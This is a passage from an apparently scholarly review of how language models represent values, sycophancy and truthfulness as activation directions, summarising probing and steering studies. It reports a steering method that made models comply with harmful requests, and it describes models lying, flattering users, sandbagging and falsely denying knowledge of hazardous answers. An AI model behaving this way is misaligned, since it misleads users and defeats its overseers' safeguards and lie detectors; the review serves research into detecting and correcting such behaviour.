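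The circle also describes people's priorities, while cosine similarities compare activations on texts. People who care a lot about power tend to care less about universalism, but a text about power need not be the opposite of a text about universalism. A model could accurately represent the two ideas as directions at right angles and store the conflict between them elsewhere.

Models may also organise values in their own way. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) derived five factors from model-written text. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality went together, and all three conflicted with risk-taking. The factors form a circle that differs from Schwartz's. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) found that vectors for values in the same part of Schwartz's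 circle resemble each other, but concluded that models "do not replicate the human value system".

Models can nevertheless reproduce the human pattern when researchers ask them to play people with different values. In *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), the questionnaire answers of these simulated populations formed Schwartz's circle in every model tested. This is good evidence that the models have learned how human values relate to each other, but not that they share human priorities.

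The right standard therefore depends on the claim. Someone who says that a vector represents the human concept of tradition should expect it to relate to other values roughly as tradition does for people, but someone who only wants to predict the side effects of steering needs to know how values are related in that particular model. In either case, the objection better explains why the best match might stop at 0.51 than why two methods gave such different results with the same model and examples.

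### Values with and without a prompt

A value vector also depends on how researchers get the model to express the value. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, collected responses to 26,334 real user queries both without special instructions ("intrinsic" expression) and with an instruction to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten original values ("prompted" expression). In each condition, they computed the difference in means between responses that expressed the value and responses that did not.

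The intrinsic and prompted vectors for each value partly overlapped. Han and colleagues extracted the shared component for each of the ten values and plotted these components in two dimensions, which preserved 72.5 per cent of their variation in Qwen2.5 7B. Related values formed clusters that fitted Schwartz's circle. The differences between the intrinsic and prompted vectors did not form this pattern, and removing the shared component weakened steering. The shared component therefore seems to contain most of the vectors' information about values.

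Subtracting the intrinsic vector from the prompted one gave a similar result for every value, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48. Steering along the average of these differences appears to make a model more obedient to its instructions. It promoted a value when the prompt told the model to hold that value, and suppressed it when the prompt told the model not to.

Han and colleagues then gave models harmful requests along with an instruction to play a character who would comply. Steering along the same average difference produced success rates of up to 98 per cent within nine attempts. Steering with a benevolence vector computed from prompted responses could therefore also make a model more willing to help with a bomb, and a test that measured only benevolence would not detect this.

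### Abstract words and concrete decisions

A value vector should also apply to texts that do not explicitly discuss the value. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes on short explanations of ten values, including equality, courage and curiosity, and then applied them to stories and to models' reasoning about decisions. In all six models tested, the probe for a value gave higher average scores to texts about that value than to texts about the others. This is a demanding test, because a definition of curiosity has little in common with a story about children deciphering an old diary. But the scores are averaged over whole sets of texts, so they do not show how often a probe is wrong about a single story.

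Adding the probes' directions changed whether the models judged a story relevant to a value and which of two actions they chose, but had no clear effect on their judgments of the abstract explanations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors. A simpler explanation is that nearly all the abstract explanations were obviously relevant or obviously irrelevant, while the researchers had removed such cases from the stories. A push that raises a probability from 50 to 73 per cent would, if it added the same amount to the log-odds, raise one of 99 per cent only to 99.6.

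The examples also raise doubts about what the directions represent. One story describes a housing complex that bans all pets, including a certified therapy dog. Qwen3 8B normally classified the story as relevant to equality, but changed its answer when Zhang and colleagues subtracted the equality direction. That direction, like Yu and colleagues' fairness direction, may only indicate that the value is at issue. In another story, a scientist persists "not by courage" but because of a huge ego. The unsteered model classified the story as unrelated to courage, but after the researchers added the courage direction, it classified the story as related, with the explanation that the text mentions courage and contrasts it with ego. This suggests the direction partly tracks courage as a topic, whether or not anyone in the story is brave.

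## Helpfulness and its counterfeit, sycophancy

Suppose two users ask a chat model to check their subtraction. One thinks that 18 − 12 is 6, the other thinks it is 5, and the model tells both that they are right. The same answer helps the first user but misleads the second. The second case is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user against the evidence. A helpfulness direction would have to separate real help from replies that only please the user. Researchers have studied sycophancy directions much more closely than helpfulness directions, so most of what is known about helpfulness comes from work on sycophancy.

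### Genuine and sycophantic agreement

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for separate directions for genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and praise. They classified replies by comparing the user's answer, the model's answer and the correct answer. The grid below shows this comparison for 18 − 12.

| | User says 6 | User says 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers 6 | Genuine agreement | Correct disagreement |
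| Model answers 5 | Incorrect disagreement | Sycophantic agreement |

A model might also answer 5 because it can't subtract. To rule this out, the researchers kept only questions the model answered correctly in at least 80 per cent of 50 attempts when nobody had suggested an answer. Besides arithmetic, they used eight sets of factual statements, on topics such as which countries cities are in and what Spanish words mean.

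The experiment varied praise independently of agreement, so a reply could call the user brilliant whether or not it agreed with them. Some control replies instead contained lukewarm remarks, such as "That's a passable question." The user was introduced as a maths professor, which made praise for simple subtraction clearly excessive.

The researchers gave the models finished replies and recorded the activation at the end of each one. They computed a direction for each behaviour by taking the mean activation for replies that showed it and subtracting the mean for all the others. In Qwen3 30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout, with cosine similarities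 below 0.2.

The directions also sorted replies better in later layers. In the early layers of Llama 3.3 70B, 4,213 of 10,000 sycophantic agreements looked like genuine ones, but in the late layers only 749 did. In the middle layers of Qwen3 30B, the AUROC for each kind of agreement was above 0.97.

Vennemeyer and colleagues then added each direction while the models answered new questions. The table shows the change in the target behaviour, followed by the largest change in either of the other two behaviours, in percentage points. Both figures are averages over all the layers where they tried steering.

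| Direction | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
| Praise | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

The effects are clearly selective, although the praise results provide little evidence about spontaneous flattery. The researchers measured praise by making the model complete a sentence beginning "you are" and having a classifier judge whether the adjective was flattering.

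### Two directions with a shared part

Genuine and sycophantic agreement could share a large component in the later layers even if their directions there are at right angles. Suppose activations have one coordinate for whether the model agrees with the user and another for whether its answer is correct. Genuine agreement is at (1, 1), sycophantic agreement at (1, 0), correct disagreement at (0, 1) and incorrect disagreement at (0, 0).

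With equal numbers of each, the three kinds of reply other than sycophantic agreement average (1/3, 2/3), so the direction for sycophantic agreement is proportional to (1, −1). The direction for genuine agreement is proportional to (1, 1). These directions are at right angles, even though their agreement components are equal. They would be identical in an early layer that represented only agreement. A model could therefore produce the drop from 0.99 to 0.07 by keeping its general representation of agreement and adding one of correctness.

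The two coordinates can also explain the selective steering. Adding (1, −1) pushes the model towards the user's answer and away from the correct one. If the correct answer is 6 and the user says 5, both pushes favour 5. If the user says 6, the pushes cancel, and genuine agreement hardly changes. Subtracting (1, 1) instead reduces genuine agreement and leaves sycophantic agreement unchanged.

Vennemeyer and colleagues are still right that the two kinds of agreement can be changed separately, but the results don't require a separate mechanism for each. The sycophantic direction may partly be a general signal that an answer is false. This would also connect sycophancy to lying, which researchers study with truth probes.

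The separation was weaker on harder questions. On 2,451 questions about popular misconceptions, without the check on the model's knowledge, Qwen3 30B agreed with the user's false claim 49.8 per cent of the time. Adding the sycophantic agreement direction raised this rate to 52.7 per cent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 45.3 per cent. Correct agreement changed by at most 0.2 points. In conversations where a user kept pressing a false belief, steering with the sycophantic direction made the model agree 0.26 turns earlier on average, while the genuine agreement direction changed the timing by 0.02 turns. However, the two directions had similar effects on how often the model reversed its position.

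### When steering against sycophancy reduces correct agreement

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, combined both kinds of agreement in one direction and got a less selective result. He gave Llama 3 8B opposing statements on 25 topics, such as "Cats are better than dogs" and "Dogs are better than cats", or "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is round". The two sides were presented in separate conversations. He classified a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with both sides more than 60 per cent of the time. Seven topics qualified, and most were matters of taste, such as tea or coffee.

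This check matters because agreement with one side may reflect a real preference. The model agreed 90 per cent of the time that books are better than films, but it also usually rejected the opposite claim, which suggests a preference rather than sycophancy.

Buchan subtracted the average activation before agreement from the average before disagreement and added the resulting vector at layer 8. Agreement on the sycophantic topics started at 93.2 per cent and fell by 88.9 per cent, while agreement with correct factual statements started at 95.7 per cent and fell by 14.3 per cent. The vector also made the model less likely to confirm that the Earth is round, a side effect that a test using only false claims would have missed.

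The choice of contrast explains much of the difference between the two studies. In the example with two coordinates, subtracting all disagreement from all agreement gives (1, 0) because correctness averages out. Pushing against that direction reduces agreement whether the user is right or wrong. Vennemeyer and colleagues included genuine agreement in the contrast set for sycophantic agreement, which gave their direction a component for correctness.

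Buchan also recorded activations before the model answered, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues recorded them after a complete reply, which already contained any mistake the model had made. Layer 8 is only a quarter of the way through Llama 3 8B, and at a similar depth in Qwen3 30B, the two agreement directions had only begun to separate.

Buchan found that activations before sycophantic and factual agreement varied along different sets of directions. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between the two sets was 0.15, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same data. But his steering vector overlapped about equally with both sets. He concludes that a distinction can be detectable in activations without being controllable by steering them. This may be true, but his vector is a poor test of it because it was computed from both kinds of agreement pooled together. A better test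 would subtract the activations for factual agreement from those for sycophantic agreement and steer with the difference. The two sets of directions may also differ because one set of examples is mostly about pets and drinks and the other is mostly about planets and vaccines.

It is unclear why the same vector affected sycophantic agreement so much more. Buchan rules out different starting points as the cause because both rates were above 90 per cent, but 20 trials per statement are too few to distinguish a 99 per cent chance of agreement from a 99.99 per cent chance. As with Zhang and colleagues' abstract explanations, steering may hardly change an answer that is nearly certain, and the model's answer about the Earth may have been much closer to certain than its answer about cats.

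The prompt's framing also had a large effect. The main prompt instructed the model to act as a friend in casual conversation and give its genuine opinion, "not a balanced analysis". With a neutral prompt, agreement on the sycophantic topics was only 5 per cent even without steering, which means that much of the sycophancy came from the assigned role. Steering at half the original strength reduced correct factual agreement by 3 per cent with the casual prompt, but with the neutral prompt it fell from 100 to 70 per cent. Testing a vector in one kind of conversation can therefore understate the damage it does in another.

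These results come mainly from one small model. In Mistral 7B, the same method lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96 to 85 per cent, which was too small a drop to test how selective the method was.

### Three factors in human ratings

People also distinguish several kinds of sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people to read conversations with a chatbot and rate its behaviour. They then used factor analysis, which identifies groups of ratings that rise and fall together, to produce a scale of eight statements in three groups.

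| Factor | Example statement | Correlation with trust in the chatbot, in two studies |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | It supported the user's viewpoint | −0.01 and 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | It showed excessive flattery | −0.26 and −0.34 |
| Excitement | It was enthusiastic about the conversation | 0.24 and 0.25 |

The factors were positively correlated, at 0.27 to 0.62 in one study and 0.44 to 0.58 in the next. A general factor accounted for an estimated 70 and 61 per cent of the variance in the total score, respectively. A one-factor model fitted the ratings significantly worse than a three-factor model.

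This pattern fits the prototype model best. A chatbot can be more or less sycophantic, and a high score on one factor can make up for a low score on another. Overlapping features would also produce positive correlations, so the general factor does not show that all sycophantic replies share a single feature. With just three factors, a model with one general factor above them fits exactly as well as one in which they are merely correlated. By contrast, sycophantic agreement alone fits the classical model, since Vennemeyer and colleagues define it by two conditions: the reply repeats the user's claim, and the claim is false.

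Rehani and colleagues produced the conversations with chatbots instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. Agreement and flattery therefore tended to occur together, which probably strengthened the general factor. In ordinary use, one may occur without the other more often.

The correlations with trust help explain why sycophancy can be mistaken for helpfulness. People who found the chatbot more excited also rated its information as better, while those who found it more obsequious rated the information as worse. A sycophantic chatbot that sounds enthusiastic might therefore seem more helpful than one that flatters obviously, even if both give the same bad advice.

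Automated judges may miss these distinctions. People rated the sycophantic chatbots 3.93 out of 5 for excitement on average, and the challenging ones 3.51. GPT-4, which rated a larger set of the same kind of conversations, gave the two groups 4.92 and 2.76. So researchers who use a language model to grade sycophancy could find a more unified concept than people perceive.

Whether praise is sycophantic also depends on who receives it. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) point out that praise suitable for a child who solves 5 + 5 would be excessive for a mathematics professor. They estimate how much praise a person's contribution deserves, given its quality and the person's expected ability, and count any praise in the reply above that amount as excess. The amount of praise alone predicted human judgments of excess with an AUROC of 0.851, and accounting for context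 raised this to 0.919.

The praise direction from the 2025 study has no such correction, because the researchers treated all praise as sycophantic. Subtracting it would presumably discourage deserved encouragement along with flattery. A single direction could still represent excessive praise if a model computed both how much praise is given and how much is deserved, since the excess is the difference between them.

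### Looking for helpfulness itself

The closest thing to a helpfulness direction may be inside a reward model, which scores replies so that another model can learn to produce better ones. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) explains that engineers typically build one by replacing a language model's output layer with a part that gives a single score, then training it on human comparisons of replies. That part usually computes a weighted sum of the last activation, which gives the reward model a direction for preferred replies by design.

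People can prefer a reply for many reasons, including flattery. Buchan cites earlier work that documents sycophancy resulting from training on human feedback. A direction for preferred replies might therefore favour sycophancy along with real help.

Steering experiments have rarely measured helpfulness separately. In *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) learned vectors for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity from human ratings. Their method beat an earlier steering method in 71.6 per cent of comparisons. But a win meant a higher average over all five attributes, so a longer reply could win without being more helpful.

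*ORBIT* (2026) reports a separate helpfulness score for models steered towards helpfulness, coherence and shorter answers at the same time. GPT-4o graded replies to 500 prompts from 0 to 4. Llama 3 8B averaged 3.468 unsteered and 3.474 with ORBIT's method, which rotates activations instead of adding a vector. Two learned methods, including the one from Nguyen and colleagues, lowered the score to 3.228 and 3.264. None of these methods made the model noticeably more helpful, but it already scored near the top of the scale, and the experiment did not test a single direction for helpfulness alone.

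Nguyen and colleagues give an example of how such a direction could go wrong. When a user asks "How has immigration harmed the job market?", a model trained only to be helpful may accept the premise and explain the supposed harm. This does what the user asked but may reinforce a mistaken belief.

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) compared the changes in a model's weights after training for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and found a positive but moderate cosine similarity. This fits the view that helpfulness is not the opposite of harm, but the evidence is indirect because changes in weights are not directions in activation space. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction linked to a chat model's default persona as an assistant. A model could keep that persona while giving useless advice, so the axis doesn't measure helpfulness.

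### The three tests for sycophancy and helpfulness

Directions for particular kinds of sycophancy do very well on the sorting test in simple settings, but a direction for sycophancy as a whole is less promising. The direction for praise is nearly at right angles to the one for sycophantic agreement, so a direction computed from one behavior would probably miss the other, much as the insult direction missed the weapon instructions.

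Steering against sycophancy as a whole can still work. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a difference-in-means vector from mixed examples overlaps with each behaviour in the mixture, so subtracting it can reduce several at once. The side effects depend on the contrast set. If the examples of sycophancy mostly show agreement and the contrast examples mostly show disagreement, subtracting the vector will also make the model less likely to agree with users who are right.

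A single direction fails the structure test because it cannot distinguish agreement from praise. Its relations to other concepts may not match human perceptions either. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025), a preliminary study, found that the sycophancy vector was most similar to a vector for extraversion, whereas participants in Rehani and colleagues' studies associated sycophancy more strongly with agreeableness. However, the two teams used different personality questionnaires, and Jain and colleagues had not yet tested whether steering with the extraversion vector makes a model more sycophantic.

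The evidence is too indirect to judge helpfulness on any of the three tests. No published experiment seems to have computed separate directions for doing what a user asks, serving the user's further aims and serving the user's well-being. The customer who is trying to quit smoking would make a good test case. Adding the first direction should make a model more likely to find the cigarettes as asked, and adding the third should make it more likely to mention the customer's plan to quit.

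## Truthfulness: general and domain-specific directions

A model that repeats a user's mistake gives a false answer, but whether it is lying also depends on what it believes and intends. In *Prototype Semantics* (1981), a study of the English word "lie", Linda Coleman and Paul Kay measured how much falsity, belief and intent each matter to people. A weighted sum of the three closely reproduces their results, which is encouraging for the idea that a single direction could capture lying. However, researchers have found some directions in language models that cover many kinds of falsehood and others that cover only one.

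### Eight stories about lying

Coleman and Kay proposed that a typical lie has three elements: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. They wrote eight stories, one for each combination of these elements, and asked 71 native speakers of American English whether the character had lied and how sure they were that others would agree. They combined the two answers into a score from 1 (very sure it was not a lie) to 7 (very sure it was), with 4 for anyone who couldn't tell. They kept the answers of 67 people.

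In *Indonesians do not believe in lying*, Adha (2020) repeated the experiment with slightly adapted stories and kept the answers of 102 Indonesian speakers. The table gives the average scores from both studies.

| Story | False | Believed false | Meant to deceive | American score | Indonesian score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who has eaten a cake denies it | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6.96 | 6.89 |
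| A girl claims to be sick to avoid a test, and really is | No | Yes | Yes | 5.16 | 3.27 |
| A guest politely calls a dismal party terrific | Yes | Yes | No | 4.70 | 5.25 |
| A man with tickets to a match phones in sick, and really is | No | Yes | No | 4.61 | 1.63 |
| A boy hides his destination by naming a shop on the way, unaware that it has moved | Yes | No | Yes | 3.66 | 5.05 |
| A woman avoids saying that she met her ex by truthfully saying he has been ill | No | No | Yes | 3.48 | 3.22 |
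| A nurse mixes up two patients' charts | Yes | No | No | 2.97 | 4.59 |
| A player truthfully blames someone else for moving a piece | No | No | No | 1.06 | 1.24 |

Coleman and Kay asked Americans to score how well stories fit the word "lie", varying three elements: whether the statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker intended to deceive. In all 19 pairs where one story had every element of the other and at least one more, most participants gave the fuller story the higher score, according to the study's conclusion, quoted in hellog's *「嘘」のプロトタイプ意味論* (2016), a Japanese blog post about prototypes. Coleman and Kay inferred that no element is necessary and that belief counts most, followed by intention and then falsity.

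The American averages are close to a weighted sum of three features. If every story starts at 1.6 and gains 2.6 points when the speaker believes the statement is false, 1.5 when the speaker intends to deceive and 1.0 when the statement is false, the totals come within about half a point of all eight averages. A direction through these three features would therefore rank the stories much as the Americans did. But the same calculation on the Indonesian answers gives 0.7 for belief, 1.4 for intention and 3.1 for falsity. The two sets of weights have a cosine similarity of only 0.65, so a "lie" direction would depend on whose judgments the researcher used.

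These averages are weaker evidence for a graded concept than they seem. A score near 4 can come from people who are all unsure, or from two groups who each apply a strict definition and disagree about which one is right. The wording of the question also matters, as Adha's later dissertation shows with a case from Turri and Turri. Jacob thinks his friend Mary is at her brother's house and tells federal agents that she is at the grocery store, where she happens to be. Only 10 per cent of people said he lied when they could also answer that he "only thinks he lied". Other researchers reworded the options and got 81 per cent, or 58 per cent when they pointed out that the statement was true.

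### The dispute over truth directions

Most truth probes target whether a statement is false, the element that mattered least to the Americans. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) review the conflicting evidence in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. Marks and Tegmark found truth directions that worked across topics and sentence structures, while Levinstein and Herrmann found that some earlier classifiers failed when statements contained "not". Bürger and colleagues then proposed that representing truth requires two dimensions, one of which depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative.

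Part of this conflict comes from the choice of layer. Poulis and colleagues trained linear probes in Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". The probes were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers did well on both kinds.

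The reversal makes sense if the early layers represent only whether a city and a country belong together. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both pair a city with its own country, but only the first is true. Truth depends on both the pairing and whether the sentence is negated, so, as in the fairness example, it has no direction until a later layer combines the two. On this account, the two-dimensional picture describes an intermediate stage of the computation, which is how Poulis and colleagues interpret it.

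The type of statement or task matters as well as the layer. In the same model, directions for the truth of arithmetic statements emerged later than those for simple facts, and Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on facts generalised poorly to tasks with several steps of reasoning.

### Five kinds of truth and two unusual kinds of lying

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that both sides of the dispute are right, because a model has some directions for truth in general, some for truth in a single domain, and some that several domains share. The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and five types of truth.

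| Type | Example of a true statement or honest act |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information" |

Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements of each type except the ethical statements, which came from an existing dataset. The false versions were created in several ways, such as adding "not", changing a number or substituting a wrong name, so that a probe could not rely on one kind of wording.

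For sycophantic lying, the researchers first asked the model science and maths questions with no hint of what the user thought. They repeated the questions with a biography of the user as an expert who favoured one answer. An example counted as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer, and as honest if the user had favoured the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe that detected only agreement could not distinguish lies from honest answers.

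The "expectation-inverted" examples began with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues counted the true ones as lies. This stretches the ordinary concept of lying, because someone who makes a true statement in this setting neither says nor believes anything false. But the examples are a useful test because a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would have an AUROC of 0 on them.

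Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own domain. Probes trained on one of the five types of truth also worked well on the other four, and on some existing tests in which models lie about insider trading, play deceptive roles or deliberately underperform. But their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A single probe trained on all the domains roughly matched the best specialised probe in each one.

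The sycophancy result has another possible explanation. A model that switches its answer in response to a professor of physics may have updated its belief, in which case it isn't lying. Llama switched in only 8.5 per cent of cases, and less often when its confidence had been high. To make such updates less likely, the researchers kept only examples where the model's confidence had been high, or only those where its original answer had been correct, with similar results. Neither filter guarantees that the model still held its original belief when it switched.

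### What failed transfer leaves open

Two domains can share a truth direction even when a probe trained on one fails on the other. In the six-feature example, the direction found from ABC alone failed to sort DEF, although another direction sorted both. Similarly, nothing in training on facts would lead a probe to include a feature that matters only for sycophancy. The combined probe succeeded, which shows that a single direction could cover all the domains and that training on the narrower sets had not found it.

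But the combined probe may not have found anything that all the falsehoods share. ABC and DEF share no feature either, and a probe with 8,192 weights can easily add up separate signals. The expectation-inverted examples make this especially likely, because the probe has to score a true statement as honest in ordinary conversation and as dishonest when the model is playing a liar. Literal truth alone cannot produce that reversal, so the probe must use something else, such as whether the statement fits the assigned role or a feature found only in those examples.

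The combined probe was also trained on examples from every domain. Its high scores on new examples rule out mere memorisation, but they do not show how it would handle a new kind of lie. Ying and colleagues recommend training lie detectors on diverse data and warn that the detectors may still miss new kinds of deception.

### A better measure of agreement between probes

Ordinary cosine similarity did a poor job of predicting which probes would transfer. It was near zero for most pairs, including definitional and empirical truth, where the transfer AUROC was 0.99. Ying and colleagues replaced it with a version that takes account of how activations vary:

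weighted cosine = (a · Σb) ÷ √[(a · Σa)(b · Σb)]

Here a and b are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together.

Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9) ÷ 10 = −0.8, so the probes look nearly opposite. Weighting each coordinate by its variance gives a cosine of (100 − 9) ÷ (100 + 9) = 0.83. The probes have opposite weights on the second coordinate, but that coordinate varies little between texts, so they give most texts similar scores.

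Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98), compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. It tracks transfer closely because it equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe separates true from false statements well in a domain, another probe that gives almost the same scores there will too. The weighted cosine explains where transfer succeeds, but it cannot predict how well a probe will perform on an unknown kind of lie, because calculating it requires a probe for that kind.

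Ordinary cosine similarity can therefore make trained probes look more independent than they are in practice. This could be true of Reblitz-Richardson's probes for moral foundations, which had low cosine similarities.

### General, shared and specific directions

Ying and colleagues looked for directions of different scope by training a probe on all the domains, removing its direction from the activations, training another probe on what was left, and repeating the process. The first direction classified 85 to 100 per cent of examples correctly, depending on the domain. Several later directions, all at right angles to the first, also worked across the domains. So even one layer of one model had more than one general direction.

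The researchers then removed the general directions and those shared by groups of domains. Probes trained on a single domain could still tell true statements from false ones in that domain, but most were near chance on the others. These domain-specific directions might represent a kind of truth specific to that domain, or they might reflect the wording of false statements in one dataset. Accuracy on that dataset can't distinguish between these explanations, but testing the directions on a second, independently written dataset from the same domain would help.

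In another experiment, the researchers erased the information that separated true from false in one domain and retrained the probes for the other domains. Each retrained probe still worked on its own domain but now transferred to only some of the others. When the researchers estimated which groups of domains shared directions, groups of three to six domains accounted for the largest shares, but some directions were common to all the domains.

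In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, M R Bhandari and colleagues (2026) conclude that a single direction misses part of the signal for correctness. They had three small models answer trivia questions, added the word "True" or "False" after each answer, and trained probes to judge whether the added word was right. Non-linear probes had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.76, compared with 0.61 to 0.71 for the best linear ones, and transferred better in five of six tests on other datasets. However, this task requires comparing the added word with the correctness of the answer. A non-linear probe can make that comparison itself, so correctness alone might still lie along a single direction.

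### Directions that can be read but do not steer

Ying and colleagues tested whether the directions affect behaviour in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They used 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then measured how much steering changed the log-probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one.

The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increased the ratio between the two probabilities by about 5 per cent. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, which reduced the ratio by about 7 per cent. Where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, the changes were about +0.10 for the domain-specific directions and −0.11 for the general one. The helpful directions mostly made the wrong answer less likely, while the general direction made both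 answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

The researchers suggest that a general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence what the model writes. A probe could then use the general direction to detect many kinds of falsehood even though that direction doesn't affect the model's output. This is possible, but a simpler explanation is that a direction's relevance to the questions mattered more than its scope. Every question was about a fact, and most of the specific directions came from factual datasets, whereas the general one also covered sycophancy. The direction for sycophancy alone did even more harm than the general one, although it is as specific as the others. Steering with the general direction on sycophantic, ethical and fictional examples as well would help to separate these explanations.

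A good probe may also steer badly for a statistical reason. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is higher by 1 for true statements but also varies with the topic, while the second coordinate depends only on the topic. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, with weights (1, −1), to cancel out the topic. But true and false statements differ on average only in the first coordinate, so their difference in means is (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) to an activation would change the topic as well as the truth.

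Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found this pattern in three models from different families. They built a series of directions from a probe of this kind to the difference in means, and compared them at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on neutral text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best one for probing.

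This could explain part of the general direction's failure, since that direction came from a trained probe. It can't fully explain the contrast with the domain-specific directions, because those came from trained probes too and most of them helped. A general probe may have to cancel out more unrelated variation, which would move its direction further from the difference in means, but Ying and colleagues did not test this. They could test it by repeating the experiment with both kinds of direction computed as differences in means.

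*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports a larger gap between reading and steering. Its deception probe carried over from one family of small models to others with an average AUROC of 0.93. But adding the probe's direction to honest responses produced no coherent lies, and subtracting it from deceptive ones never restored the truth, in eight attempts each. Most of the deceptive prompts began with the same role-play instructions, which the honest prompts lacked. The probe may therefore have learned to detect role-play, and adding a role-play signal wouldn't specify which false answer to give.

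### How post-training moves sycophancy away

Ying and colleagues studied the effect of post-training by training probes on the non-ethical types of truth in base and chat models, then testing them on sycophantic lying. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. The direction for sycophancy was also less similar to those for the other types of truth after post-training.

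The researchers suggest that this change may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. If a chat model represents giving in to a user differently from other falsehoods, whatever normally discourages it from stating falsehoods might not stop it from giving in. The evidence is only a correlation, and post-training changes many other things about a model. In two Qwen models, the effect appeared only when the researchers used a stronger penalty on large probe weights. A better test would bring the two representations closer together in a chat model and check whether it gives in less often.

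Probes for ordinary falsehoods don't detect sycophancy well in these chat models. This also suggests that Vennemeyer and colleagues' direction for sycophantic agreement is not only a general signal that an answer is false, though it might partly be one. However, the two studies used different questions. Vennemeyer's models could reliably answer theirs, so they were less likely to have been persuaded by the user.

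### Truthfulness under the three tests

Truthfulness passes the sorting test over a wide range, since a probe trained on one type of truth can sort four others. It fails on some kinds of lie that the training examples did not cover. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes one such failure on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that models produced themselves. In one of its datasets, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they can answer. The benchmark's standard probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset, so it usually rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

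In this dataset, "I do not know the answer" can be a lie or an honest reply, depending on what the model knows. Al Zami and colleagues put identical denials after 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and computed a "knowledge direction" from the difference between the two sets. This direction separated lies from honest denials in two of four models and narrowly in a third. Detecting these lies seems to require information about what the speaker knows, which a probe for false statements about the world may not capture.

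The general direction fails the steering test on factual questions, and its effect on other kinds of truth is unknown. The domain-specific directions do better, but their effects are too small to make a model reliably truthful. A difference in means is probably a better starting point than a probe.

A single direction also fails the structure test. It can score a nurse's mistake lower than a deliberate lie, as the Americans did, but it can't show that the nurse unintentionally said something false, while the girl who claimed to be sick meant to deceive but told the truth. Researchers could use Coleman and Kay's design to test whether models represent these elements separately. They could write many stories for each of the eight combinations, compute separate directions for falsity, belief and intention, and check whether steering along one changes the model's judgments of the other two.

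## Steering with several directions, regions or stored examples

A single vector for lying would have to combine falsity, belief and intention, and one for harm would have to cover both insults and weapon instructions. An engineer could instead use several vectors, a region of activation space or a collection of stored examples. Single vectors often fail even on much simpler behaviours, which is another reason to consider these alternatives.

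### Predicting when a vector will fail

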